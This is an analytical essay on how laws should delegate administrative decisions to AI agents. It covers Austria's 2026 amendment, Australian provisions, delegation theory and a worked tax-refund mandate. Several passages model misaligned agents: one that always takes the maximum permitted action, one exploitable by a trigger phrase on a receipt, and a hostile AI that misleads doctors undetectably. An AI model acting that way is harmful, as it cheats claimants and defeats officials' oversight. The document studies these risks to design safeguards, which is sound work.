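Until 2026 Austria's general code of administrative procedure required a human official to approve every written decision, even when a machine had produced thousands of identical ones. Unapproved decisions had no legal effect. The government's amending bill (Parlament Österreich, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*) adds a section 18a that drops this requirement for whole classes of cases. The lower house passed the amendment on 23 September 2026 (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen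 für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026), and the upper house approved it on 8 October (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026).

Under section 18a, as the government introduced it, the highest authority for a subject chooses by ordinance which matters a machine may decide. If it has not, the authority that handles the cases may issue the ordinance. The matter must be suitable, given the facts, the legal questions and the state of technology. The authority must keep a "determining influence" over the process, which requires at least a system it can trace, a documented test phase, the ability to intervene and continuing checks that the decisions are lawful. It must publish the list of automated matters, and may automate only cases that begin after publication. Anyone who receives an automated decision can object within two weeks, which cancels the decision and requires a human to decide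 the case again.

The phrase "determining influence" comes from a 1987 ruling of Austria's Constitutional Court on whether a valid decision must originate in a particular person's mental process, the question that later divided the Australian judges in *Pintarich*. According to the notes to the March 2026 draft, Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the court held that it need not, but that the authority named on the decision must actually be able to determine how the machine produces it. An official can do this with a rule-based program by approving it, because the program fixes the outcome of every case in advance. The drafters conceded that the same does not readily hold for machine learning. Section 18a nevertheless covers both, with no separate standard for systems whose output nobody can work out beforehand.

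Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, told the committee that only mass decisions on similar applications, such as those for subsidies, would qualify, not individual building permits (APA-OTS, *KI in der Verwaltung*, 2026). A ministry representative ruled out letting AI weigh evidence. The bill as introduced contains none of these limits, only the word "suitable". The March notes are more permissive than the German rule on discretion, since they do not treat it as a bar in itself, particularly where the administration has fixed in advance how to exercise it. The government concedes in its impact assessment (Parlament Österreich, *Vorblatt*) that nobody can yet foresee in which matters, or how widely, authorities will use the new power.

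The power also grew between the draft and the bill. The March draft let only the highest authority choose the matters for automated treatment, and people could refuse such treatment at the start of a procedure. The June bill let lower authorities choose where their superiors had not, and it removed the right to refuse in advance. The section also covers some administrative fines, including anonymous penalty notices, of which Austrian authorities issued about 5.8 million in 2024.

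The digital-rights group epicenter.works objected in its letter *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026) that this moves a central decision from parliament to the administration. The group accepted automation for clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures, but not for language models. Weeks earlier, the government's own AI assistant, ida, had described the serving vice-chancellor as a former member of the government and invented a minister. The government side wanted a framework open to new technology, and one of its deputies, Wolfgang Gerstl, defended the bill on that ground, according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*. The letter countered that parliament can change the law once the systems have proved themselves.

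The letter makes the stronger argument. People usually defend a power in reserve on the grounds that legislation is slow, but this amendment went from published draft to final vote in about seven months. A department that wants to automate a new class of decisions will probably need longer than that for procurement and testing.

### Forty-six Australian provisions

Australia authorises automated government decisions Act by Act. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 such Acts in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). A provision added to one of them in 2001 lets the head of the social security department "arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". Some of the provisions grant only this authority, while more recent ones tend to include safeguards.

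The Royal Commission into Robodebt criticised this patchwork in 2023 and asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework. Robodebt demanded repayments from welfare recipients by spreading their annual income evenly over the year and treating any mismatch with their fortnightly reports as a debt. In 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not validly base a debt on the averaging alone. The 2001 clause was in force throughout, but it could not have made the scheme lawful, because permission to use a computer does not make the rule the computer applies lawful. Likewise, if the refund agent's instructions misstate the Act, a section of the enabling law allowing the use of AI will not make the resulting decisions lawful.

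The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, whose lawyers draft the government's bills, advises departments that a system needs express authority in legislation if it makes administrative decisions itself (*Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, 2025). The provision should list the sections of the Act under which the system may act. Senate committees generally expect the Act itself to specify the permitted decisions, and a department that wants to leave some of them to a legislative instrument has to justify it. In Austria, an ordinance normally specifies the permitted decisions.

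The Senate committees look at whether any of the decisions involve discretion or evaluation, whether the system might apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual treatment, and whether the department consulted the Attorney-General's Department. OPC's examples of evaluative decisions include whether someone is "a fit and proper person" and whether someone has made reasonable efforts. For these decisions, OPC suggests that a department might write procedures setting out when its officials would always, or never, be satisfied. Such procedures are hard to reconcile with the committees' concern about fixed criteria unless the system decides only the clear cases at either end and leaves the rest to people.

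Under OPC's guidance, the Act must also specify who can arrange for the system's use. This will be the minister or someone senior, and often that person cannot delegate the decision. OPC advises departments to consider not automating some functions at all, such as the review of earlier decisions.

OPC's shorter *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) drops much of this detail and sends departments to the Attorney-General's Department before they instruct a drafter. According to the earlier version, the Attorney-General's Department was preparing a standard framework that an Act or a legislative instrument could trigger. The framework would replace 46 uneven provisions with one decent set of safeguards. But if a minister's instrument can trigger it without a further Act, Australia will have moved some way towards the Austrian model.

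Another weakness of the old provisions is that the term "computer program" also covers language models. In 2001 it was a fair description of relatively simple rules-based systems, which calculate a payment from a formula in the Act. The Attorney-General's Department says most federal automation is of this kind. A clause written for such systems could therefore authorise an agent that parliament did not foresee in 2001 and has never voted on.

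### The dispute over broad delegation

The Austrian argument repeats an older American one about whether legislatures should delegate broad powers at all. Theodore Lowi argued in *The End of Liberalism* (1969) that when Congress gives an agency a vague goal, the real lawmaking becomes a negotiation between the agency and whichever interests are organised enough to take part. He wanted the courts to revive the strict doctrine of 1935 and the statutes establishing agencies to expire after five to ten years.

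David Schoenbrod, who had sued the government over lead in petrol as an environmental lawyer, also accused legislators of cowardice. In *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) he argued that delegation lets them take the credit for a popular goal and blame the agency for the costs. A member of Congress can vote for clean air and leave an agency to decide which refineries close, so she doesn't have to justify a closure to the people who work there.

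In *Prodelegation* (1985), Jerry Mashaw argued, against critics like Lowi, that broad delegation can make government more responsive to voters. Voters seldom follow the details of statutes, so more detail would not obviously give them more control. But they elect a president, who appoints the people in charge of the agencies. A statute written twenty years ago reflects what voters wanted then and is hard to amend. If the statute gives the agency discretion, a new administration can change course without waiting for Congress. The argument also works in a parliamentary system, where the minister depends on a majority that the voters have just elected.

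Mashaw's reason holds only if elections affect how individual cases are decided. An AI agent strengthens part of that connection. A new minister who wanted more lenient treatment of late refund claims would once have had to retrain several hundred clerks, some of whom disagreed with him. With the refund agent, the Director changes a paragraph of its instructions and the new policy applies to every claim the next morning.

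However, this works only for matters the minister has thought to mention. Elsewhere the agent relies on dispositions it acquired in training by an unelected company, and an election does not change them. Clerks are also unelected and fill gaps with their own opinions, but their opinions differ, they can ask a supervisor, and they can tell a new minister what the office usually does. To learn what the agent usually does, the office may have to review thousands of its decisions. The agent's speed also has a drawback, because several hundred clerks would have time to object to an unlawful instruction before carrying it out.

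Mashaw's argument therefore supports parliament giving a minister broad discretion, but not the minister passing that discretion on to an AI agent. A statute can reasonably leave policy open if it obliges the minister to settle the policy in published rules before the agent applies it. This would not satisfy Schoenbrod, since legislators could still avoid the hard votes, but the rules would at least be published under a minister's name.

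### A stated objective

Coglianese and Lehr, and later Coglianese and Lai, think machine learning passes the American test because it needs a mathematically precise objective. That is a good argument if the legislature writes the objective.

The agency or its contractor normally writes the AI agent's detailed instructions. Under *Whitman*, an agency cannot supply the principle that Congress left out, so the precision of those instructions does not help with the constitutional question about delegation.

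An agent built on a language model raises a different difficulty. It was trained on mathematically precise objectives, first to predict text and then to produce answers that its developers rated highly. Neither objective has anything to do with tax, and the agent's goal in the tax office comes from its written instructions.

Suppose the tax act lets the office accept a late claim if the claimant had reasonable cause for the delay. An older kind of model might predict whether officials would have accepted the claim. Its objective would be precise, although it would copy the officials' mistakes along with their judgment. The refund agent instead interprets the words "reasonable cause" itself. If it accepts illness but not bereavement as reasonable cause, it has made a choice that parliament, the minister or the Director should have made.

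An American court would probably still uphold the statute, since courts have accepted "the public interest", which is much less definite than "reasonable cause". So Coglianese and Lehr are likely to be right about the result, but only because the test is lenient. It was designed to maintain the division of power between Congress and the executive, so passing it is weak evidence that anyone has told the machine what to do.

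### The clauses

For the refund agent, the enabling section of the tax act might read:

> (1) The Director of Refunds may use an AI system to decide claims under sections 40 to 52 of this Act. The system may work from instructions in ordinary language. (2) A decision of the system is the Director's decision. (3) The system may not decide objections, impose penalties or reopen a claim the office has paid. (4) The system must apply this Act and the rules the minister has published under it. Where these do not settle a claim, an official decides it. (5) The Director may not start the system until she has tested it on past claims and published the results. (6) The minister may by regulation remove matters from this section but may not add any. (7) This section lapses after four years unless parliament renews it. (8) If the system decides a claim this section does not allow it to decide, a payment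 stands and a refusal has no effect.

Clause 1 follows the Australian practice of listing sections, and it names language models explicitly so that members of parliament know what they are voting for. Clause 4 puts the conclusion about Mashaw into law. It will cause the most argument, because no set of rules covers every case and somebody has to judge when a claim falls outside them.

A tax office might fairly complain that clause 6 is too rigid. Even if the agent does well for two years, the minister will have to go back to parliament before the agent can handle, say, refunds for businesses. The clause could instead let the minister add matters by regulation once parliament has approved the draft, which requires a vote but not a full bill. That seems an acceptable compromise for tax refunds but a poor one for decisions about asylum or child custody, where a full debate is worth the delay.

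Clause 8 deals with a problem in the strict Austrian rule, under which a decision that lacks both human approval and a valid ordinance never comes into being. The rule protects people the machine has refused, but people it has paid could be asked to return the money because the tax office got its paperwork wrong. The office should bear that risk unless the claimant lied.

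## How much discretion to grant

Under clause 4 of the sample law, the refund agent makes no policy, because an official decides every claim that the minister's published rules do not settle. But the agent still has to judge facts, such as what a blurred receipt shows or whether 70% of a taxpayer's phone bill was for work, as she claims. The mandate must state how far the agent may go in such cases without asking. Economists have worked on a simplified version of this problem since the late 1970s. Their solution is a formula, so anyone can change its assumptions and see how the answer changes when the delegate is an AI agent.

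### The best limit for a biased delegate

The standard model of delegation comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. Suppose, for example, that a tax office refunds work expenses of up to €1,000. The correct refund, θ (theta), is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for €1,000. The delegate reads the file and sees θ. The principal does not, but can decide in advance which amounts the delegate may pay.

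The principal wants to pay exactly θ, and the delegate wants to pay θ + b, where b is the delegate's bias. A delegate with b = 0.1 wants to overpay everyone by €100. The principal's loss on a claim is the square of the distance between the payment and θ, so one error of €200 is as bad as four errors of €100.

Without delegation, the principal must pay everybody the same amount, as tax systems do when they grant a flat-rate allowance. The best flat rate is €500, with an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With full discretion, the delegate pays θ + b every time and the loss is b². Full discretion therefore beats the flat rate when b is below about 0.29.

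The principal can do better than either with a cap, c. The delegate pays what it likes up to c, and pays c whenever it would like to pay more, which happens when θ is above c − b. Below that point the loss is still b² a claim. Above it the loss is (c − θ)². Adding these up over all values of θ gives:

Expected loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The expected loss is smallest when (1 − c)² = b², so for b up to 1/2 the best cap is c = 1 − b, which gives an expected loss of b² − (4/3)b³. The cap should equal the average correct amount among the claims that hit it, because those claims all get the same payment. Their correct amounts run from c − b to 1, and the average equals c only when c = 1 − b.

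| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

With a bias of 0.1, delegation cuts the loss by almost 90%, and little of that reduction comes from the cap. The typical error, measured as the square root of the loss, falls from about €289 to €93. With a bias of 0.5, the delegate wants to pay at least €500 on every claim, so it always pays the €500 cap. This is the same as the flat rate, so delegation gains nothing.

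Holmström's result applies when all values of θ are equally likely. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give more general conditions under which a single permitted range is best. These conditions hold when the delegate's aims are close enough to the principal's.

An office that launches a new refund may not know how the correct amounts are distributed. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, therefore judge each rule by its loss at the worst possible value of θ. Among fixed rules, they find that full discretion is best if b is at most 1/2, and no discretion is best if b is larger. The office can keep a cap at 1 − b and do equally well on this test, because the loss under the cap never exceeds b².

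They also find that a lottery can beat any fixed rule. With b = 0.5, if the delegate must pay 0.25 with probability one third and may otherwise choose anything from 0.5 to 1, the worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. A tax office seems unlikely to adopt this, because two taxpayers with identical receipts could face different rules because of a draw. At a bias of 0.1, the gain from their best lottery is negligible anyway.

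### Legislators and their allies

The model supports two rules of thumb. A principal should grant more discretion when the delegate has more information that the principal lacks. If the correct amounts in some class of claims all lay within €200 of each other, the best flat rate would never be off by more than €100, and a delegate with a €100 bias would do no better. The principal should also grant less discretion the more the delegate's aims differ from its own, which political scientists call the ally principle.

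*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves the ally principle for a setting in which an algorithm also gives the principal information. Greater misalignment never raises the principal's payoff from delegating and sometimes lowers it. The principle can fail when the delegate has to work to find out θ. According to *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), a delegate who starts out less sure than the principal about the right choice will investigate more, and the principal can gain from the extra information despite their different beliefs. That is a good reason to hire an auditor who is less sure than the office, but it matters less for software, whose effort on each claim depends largely on how much computing the office pays for.

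Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, argue that Congress follows the ally principle in practice. Congress gains from delegating subjects that it handles badly, such as the closure of military bases, where every member protects her own district. But delegation also allows what they call bureaucratic drift, in which an agency moves policy away from what Congress enacted, and the change stands unless the House, the Senate and the president all agree to reverse it. On their account, legislators set the limits of discretion where these gains and losses balance at the margin, which is also how the formula sets the cap.

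*Delegating Powers* tests the ally principle by measuring discretion and bias. It measures discretion as the share of provisions in 247 significant laws from 1947 to 1992 that delegate policymaking power to the executive. Lavertu, who reused the data, calls this measure imperfect but by far the best for its coverage of different policies. The book uses party to measure bias, comparing periods when one party held both Congress and the presidency with periods of divided government. As the ally principle predicts, Congress delegated less under divided government. The book also argues, according to Postell (2023), that a divided government gives power to officers whom the president cannot easily control.

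A study of Congress alone cannot show how legislatures with different resources behave, so *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* (Huber, Shipan and Pfahler, 2001) compares American states. In 1995 and 1996 all of them were under pressure to change Medicaid, the public health programme mainly for people on low incomes, because its costs had roughly tripled since 1987. The study counts the words of new Medicaid law that 48 states enacted in those two years, on the theory that a longer law leaves an agency less choice. South Dakota enacted 216 words and California 277,496. Alaska's bill on managed care, at just over 600 words, required the agency to design at least two pilot projects, while the Massachusetts bill used more than 3,000 to specify matters such as whom to enrol and where to put the clinics.

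States wrote more detailed law when the governor faced a legislature that the other party controlled in both chambers. They also did so when their legislators were more professional, as measured by pay, and when the legislature had no power to veto agency rules later. Distrust led to detail only where legislators were able to write it, and legislatures with an easier way to correct the agency wrote less. Huber and Shipan (2002) found the same pattern in parliamentary systems in *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems*, a chapter of their book *Deliberate Discretion?*. There, the distrust is often between coalition partners, since each party holds ministries that the others cannot run.

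Later studies reach similar conclusions. Farhang (2021) finds that Congress, in a period of party polarisation, has increasingly written laws designed to limit the power of agencies and presidents. Holmgren and Dahlstrom (2024) conclude that ministers in parliamentary governments may have much less discretion than people usually think.

Word counts are a crude measure, because some countries habitually draft long statutes. Huber and colleagues also list two studies from the 1990s that cast doubt on whether politicians delegate strategically at all. On balance, the research makes a good case that legislators limit delegates they distrust, but it doesn't show that citizens get better decisions as a result.

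It also depends on party affiliation. A politician can make a decent guess at b from the party of the president or the minister, but a language model has no party, and its vendor's assurances are a poor substitute.

### When nobody knows the bias

In Holmström's model, the principal knows b exactly. A tax office can estimate it by running the refund agent on old claims and comparing the results with what officials found. If the agent overpays by €100 on average, then b is about 0.1 for claims like those. But the agent may still behave quite differently on claims unlike the old ones, or once a claimant discovers that a certain phrase on a receipt makes it approve anything.

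The model can include this. Suppose that the agent has a bias of 0.1 with probability 1 − q, but with probability q it always takes the highest action the office permits, whatever the file contains. In the second case its expected loss is [c³ + (1 − c)³] / 3. Weighting the two cases and minimising the total gives a new condition for the best cap:

(1 − q)b² + qc² = (1 − c)²

The best cap falls from 0.90 to about 0.87 when q is 1%, and to about 0.75 when q is 10%. If the office were certain that the agent would always take the maximum, the best cap would be 0.5, and the agent would pay the flat rate.

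If the agent is the ordinary kind, the lower cap raises the loss from 0.0087 to 0.0123. Averaged over both possibilities, though, it cuts the loss from about 0.032 to 0.025, and both figures are far below the 0.083 loss from not delegating. In this model, then, a 10% chance of a very bad agent justifies tighter limits but not a refusal to delegate. The 10% is invented, and two officials who disagreed about it would have no easy way to settle the matter. He and colleagues show that their lottery stays optimal when the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias. That helps with an agent that is somewhat too generous but not with one that might do anything.

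*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) examines a harsher case, in which the AI wants either to help or to do as much harm as it can without detection. In the paper's example, doctors know that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. They give the AI a new fact about each patient that divides the population into groups of 60% and 40%, and ask how that fact relates to whether the treatment works. Suppose that everyone who would benefit is in the smaller group. An honest AI reports this, and the doctors treat only that group. A hostile AI reports that the treatment works for two thirds of the larger group and nobody else. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits everything the doctors know. They treat the entire larger group, none of whom benefit.

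A tax office that checks its agent by comparing totals could miss mistakes in individual claims. If the clerks used to refuse 3 claims in 100 and the agent also refuses 3 in 100, the agent may still be refusing the wrong ones.

Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting the share of cases that the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need the treatment, and the only new fact the AI receives separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, the AI can cause wrong treatment of at most 1% of patients. As the doctors worry more about the worst case, they should stop relying on the AI one group at a time, starting with the groups whose outcomes are most one-sided and ending with those closest to an even split.

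Most managers would choose the opposite order, automating the easy classes and keeping the hard ones for staff. But in the paper's model the only alternative to the AI is the historical average, which is least useful when a group splits evenly. A tax office can have an official investigate the hard claims instead. The group-by-group approach still carries over, and *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives another argument for it. Handing an AI every decision makes sense only if its values align almost perfectly with the principal's, but moderate alignment can be enough for handing over particular types of decision, provided the AI is accurate enough in them.

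### Errors that arrive together

The delegation model adds up losses claim by claim, so its total is the same whether mistakes come one at a time or all at once, but that difference matters a great deal to a tax office.

Take 10,000 claims, less than two days' work for the refund agent, and an error rate of 1%. The expected number of errors is 100 however they arise. What changes is the spread around that number. For n claims with error rate p, when the correlation between errors on any two claims is ρ (rho), the standard deviation is:

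√( np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

If the errors are independent, the correlation ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 10, so the office can expect between 80 and 120 errors in nearly every batch. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 315. This could happen if an agent gets everything right in about 91 batches out of 100 and makes nearly 1,100 mistakes in each of the other nine.

The 0.1 is an assumption, and the office would have to run its own tests to get a real figure. Some correlation is almost certain, though, because one agent does the work of several hundred clerks.

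An appeals unit that can easily correct 100 wrong decisions may need months to correct 1,100. But errors with a shared cause are easier to fix. Once someone finds the fault, the office can repair it for everyone and trace all the claims it affected, whereas unrelated errors have to be found one by one.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives and monitoring, the usual ways to control delegates, will work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. If he is even partly right, governments will have to rely more on limits that apply before the agent acts. A limit on the size of each decision is not enough when the same error can affect many decisions, because a thousand small, wrong refusals could each fall within that limit. The mandate must also limit how many decisions of the same kind the agent may make before a person reviews them.

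### What a squared error cannot measure

The model has a single principal and a delegate with a fixed bias. A government's AI agent also receives instructions from its vendor, and an update can change its bias overnight, so a cap on its discretion based on earlier tests may no longer be right.

The model also assumes that any loss can be weighed against a gain elsewhere. That works for an overpayment of €300, which the office can ask for back or write off. But a family that loses its home because a benefit stopped cannot get the home back when the benefit resumes, and a refugee deported to danger may not survive to appeal. Making better decisions on average in other cases does not help them. Where a wrong decision cannot be undone, the limit on discretion should depend on the worst outcome rather than the expected one, and for some decisions an AI agent should have no discretion at all.

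A bigger problem is that the cap conflicts with taxpayers' rights. With a cap of 0.75, the principal knowingly underpays the one in four taxpayers who are legally entitled to more than €750. In the model, this is a reasonable tradeoff for protection against a bad agent, but it would be unlawful in a tax office. A claimant who is owed €1,000 has a right to the full amount, even if the cap lowers the office's average squared error.

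Accuracy also doesn't establish that the agent should be deciding. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that whoever knows best is entitled to rule. Rost also cites Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if he never does. On Pettit's view, a taxpayer who depends on an agent she cannot contest has lost something even when it pays her correctly. Because the sums are small, she would probably still prefer a quick and correct refund to a slow official. The objection is stronger for a parent in a custody case.

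The cap can meet the objection about rights if it limits what the agent can pay on its own rather than what a claimant can receive. The agent passes claims above €750 to an official, who pays whatever the law requires. This escalation replaces the underpayment in the model with the cost of an official's time, so the best threshold depends on that cost and is no longer exactly 0.75.

A cap of 0.75 would considerably increase officials' workload. In the model, an agent with a bias of 0.1 would choose to pay more than 0.75 on 35% of claims. If all the refund agent's work were like this, officials would receive about 1,900 claims a day, compared with 1,100 at a cap of 0.90. If staff receive more claims than they can read, the limit doesn't protect anyone, because the agent is in effect still deciding.

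Even a well-staffed office may give an AI agent more power than intended. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If the agent writes the summary from which an official decides, the agent holds much of the real authority. The official should therefore get the claimant's own documents first, and the agent's opinion afterwards, if at all.

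### The discretion field

For the refund agent, this part of the mandate might read:

> The refund agent may pay a claim for work expenses of up to €750 in full if it finds the evidence sufficient. It may refuse a claim only if a tax register shows that the claimant does not qualify. It may not pay part of a claim. It passes every other claim to an official, with the claimant's documents. Once it has refused 200 claims on the same ground in a week, it passes any further claim it would refuse on that ground to an official until the Director approves the ground. The Director may lower these limits at any time. She may raise them only after officials have checked a sample of the agent's decisions on the kind of claim affected, and she must publish the result.

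This field of the mandate lists what the agent may do, and the agent refers everything else to a person. Listing only what is forbidden would leave the agent to infer any unstated limits. Kolt illustrates the problem with an agent told to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment, and asks whether the instruction implies any limits on its conduct. An experienced clerk knows many things that no tax office would tolerate even though the manual does not forbid them, but nobody should assume that the agent knows them too.

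The ban on part payments prevents the agent from using its judgment in some cases where that would be useful, since many people claim €400 when the evidence supports €350. But it also stops the agent from reducing many claims by small amounts that few claimants would bother to contest. If €50 disputes overwhelmed an office's officials, the office could relax the ban for those disputes alone.

The last two sentences make it easier to tighten the limits than to loosen them. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority as evidence changes, based mainly on outside validation rather than the system's stated confidence. That is a sound rule for escalation too, because an agent that passes on only the claims it is unsure about will keep the ones it is confidently wrong about. The thresholds in the mandate are therefore amounts, grounds and counts, which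 the office can check without asking the agent.

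## Turning the law into instructions and permissions

The limits on the refund agent's discretion are amounts, grounds and counts, which a computer can check, but the law they serve contains no such numbers. Suppose the tax act contains the sentence "The office shall refund tax paid in excess." Before the agent can pay anyone, the Director's staff have to turn that sentence into written instructions, and engineers have to turn part of the instructions into permissions, which are settings in the office's computer systems that determine which files the agent can open and which payments it can order. A different system enforces the permissions, so they hold even if the agent fails to follow its instructions.

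### From the statute to the payment order

The sentence leaves out almost everything a clerk would need to know, and the minister's published rules supply some of it. They might define the excess as the amount by which a taxpayer's recorded payments exceed the tax the office has assessed, after deducting her work expenses, and give her four years to claim. These rules are sensible, but they already change the law's meaning. Parliament meant tax that nobody owed, whereas the rules compare two entries in the office's records. If the office assessed too much tax and the taxpayer paid it, the entries match and she gets nothing.

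The Director's staff then write instructions for the agent, such as "Pay the claim if the receipts show that the taxpayer bought the items for work." Parliament gave the office a duty, and the staff have made it depend on one kind of proof. A nurse who bought shoes for the ward and kept only her bank statement has paid too much tax, but the instruction does not tell the agent to pay her because she has no receipt.

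Finally, engineers set up the payment system. It might accept an order from the agent if the claim is open, the amount is no more than €750 and the money goes to the bank account on file. None of these conditions tests whether there is an excess, because the payment system has no information about why a taxpayer bought a pair of shoes. A payment can pass every check even when the taxpayer is owed nothing. The checks can also block a refund that the law requires, for example to the daughter of a taxpayer who has died, because her account is not the one on file.

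Officials also add requirements that nobody would guess from the statute. MeriTalk reports that Amy Gleason, the administrator of the U.S. DOGE Service, tried for months to recover tax that the District of Columbia had withheld by mistake. Her own AI agent eventually found that the city needed a utility bill to prove where she lived before it would issue the refund. The city may well have had a good reason to ask for the bill, but Gleason had searched its website for months without learning that she needed one.

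Software developers tend to make such choices out of sight. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that current practice buries decisions about an agent's authority in its prompts, its monitoring rules and the technical descriptions of its tools. In a tax office, a lawyer can look up the minister's rules, but perhaps only the engineers will ever see the line of code that made a bank statement worthless.

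### When the versions disagree

The Act, the instructions and the permissions come from different people, who change them at different times. Suppose parliament extends the time for claiming from four years to five, starting on 1 January. The minister amends the rules in February and the Director's staff rewrite the instructions in March, but nobody remembers that the claims database locks files after four years. In April the agent has instructions to pay claims whose files it cannot open.

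In law, the Act prevails over the rules and the rules prevail over the instructions, while a database setting has no legal standing. In practice the order is reversed, because the agent cannot do what its permissions prevent, whatever parliament has enacted. A claimant who appeals should win, but most of the others will probably assume they were too late.

People are less likely to complain about permissions that are too loose than about ones that are too tight. Gleason pointed out that a person who gives an agent her login may give it all the access she has, even if she wants it to do only a few tasks. Gleason was talking about agents that work for citizens, but a tax office would make the same mistake if it ran the refund agent under a clerk's login. The agent needs its own account, with only the access its work requires.

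Some contradictions between rules have no technical solution. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of a rule on evidence that requires a source which the privacy policy forbids the agent to open. The refund agent would face such a conflict if it had to confirm a work expense from an employer's staff files but data protection law barred it from reading them. The mandate should require the agent to stop and report the conflict to the Director rather than choose between the rules. An official with other means of paying should then handle the claim by hand.

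### Why no instruction is complete

More careful drafting would remove only some of these problems. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield made the classic case for this in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which compares the goals designers give AI systems to contracts. Economists had long accepted that no contract covers everything, because the parties cannot foresee every event, writing down all the ones they can foresee costs too much, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Contracts still work because law and custom supply the missing terms. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in the way. A human worker would walk round the vase without being told to, but the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes.

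They were writing about machines that pursue a numerical reward. A language model's training text includes a great deal about vases, so it would probably avoid this one. It can fill almost any gap with something plausible, so the difficulty now is knowing the source of what it adds. If the refund agent accepts the nurse's bank statement, the Director cannot easily tell whether it relied on the Act, its instructions or a habit from its training.

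In their work on the economics of contracts, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract cannot settle everything, it matters a great deal who can decide the rest, a right they called the residual right of control. A mandate also needs a rule that gives someone this right when its instructions leave a gap.

### Three rules for gaps

Suppose a flood destroys a plumber's receipts, so he sends photographs of his tools and a letter from his employer instead. The published rules require receipts, and the people who wrote them did not consider floods.

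If the agent acts on the purpose of the law, it pays the claimant, because parliament wanted people to get back tax they did not owe. But a tax act has several purposes, including protecting public money and treating similar people alike, and an agent that chooses between them is making policy. Acting on purpose can also count against a claimant. Suppose the office pays generous interest on refunds, and a wealthy taxpayer deliberately overpays to earn it. The agent might refuse the interest, although the Act promises it to everyone. Bad choices would be hard to spot, because the agent's reasons would nearly always sound persuasive.

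If the agent acts on the text, it refuses the plumber's claim. That is harsh, but the office can predict it, test it on old claims and explain it in a letter. The rule works less well when the text doesn't cover the case. If the rules do not mention bank statements at all, the agent still has to pay or refuse, so in practice it falls back on a default. That default will probably be refusal, and the claimant then loses out because the office's drafting was incomplete.

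If the agent stops and asks, an official decides, so the residual right stays with a person who answers for it. The Director can then turn the answer into a published rule about floods, so that nobody needs to ask again. The theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) treats asking, deferring, escalating and deliberately doing nothing as separate choices. The refund agent could ask the plumber for a bank statement, wait for his employer's annual figures, or pass the claim to an official. The mandate should specify which of these it may do on its own, because asking for more papers can delay a refund as much as refusing it.

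Asking takes officials' time, and the agent can only ask about gaps it notices. If it assumes that a photograph of a tool counts as a receipt, it will see no gap and will pay or refuse without telling anyone.

Clause 4 of the sample law already favours asking, since an official decides whatever the Act and the published rules leave open. The agent acts where the text gives an answer and otherwise asks the official, who may consider the Act's purpose under the supervision of the courts. This seems the best available arrangement for refunds. It would be a poor one for an ambulance service, where waiting for an answer could do more harm than a wrong guess.

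### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb give a formal account of when an agent may act without asking. Out of all the actions open to the agent, they define a delegation envelope, D, which contains an action a only if four conditions all hold:

D = { a : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

The sign ∧ means "and". The conditions concern meaning (σ), evidence (ε), procedure (π) and authority (ι). Suppose the nurse did keep her receipts and the agent is considering a €400 refund. The condition on meaning holds if her letter is a claim for work expenses and not, for example, an objection to last year's decision. The evidence must be of a kind the rules accept and come from the right year. The agent must have followed the procedure, such as checking that nobody has already paid the claim. It must also have the authority, which it does here because €400 is below its limit and the enabling law covers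 claims of this type. If any condition fails, the agent may not pay her, even if the office owes her the money. At the edge of the envelope the agent asks, and outside the envelope it escalates or does nothing.

A computer can check a limit of €750 with certainty, but the agent can only estimate whether a receipt is for work shoes. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a second version, in which the agent may act only if

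Pr[ σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) ] ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence, which must not fall as severity rises. Uncertainty accumulates across the conditions. If each is 98% likely to hold, independently of the others, the probability that all four hold is about 92%. That is enough for an action that requires 90% confidence but not for one that requires 95%.

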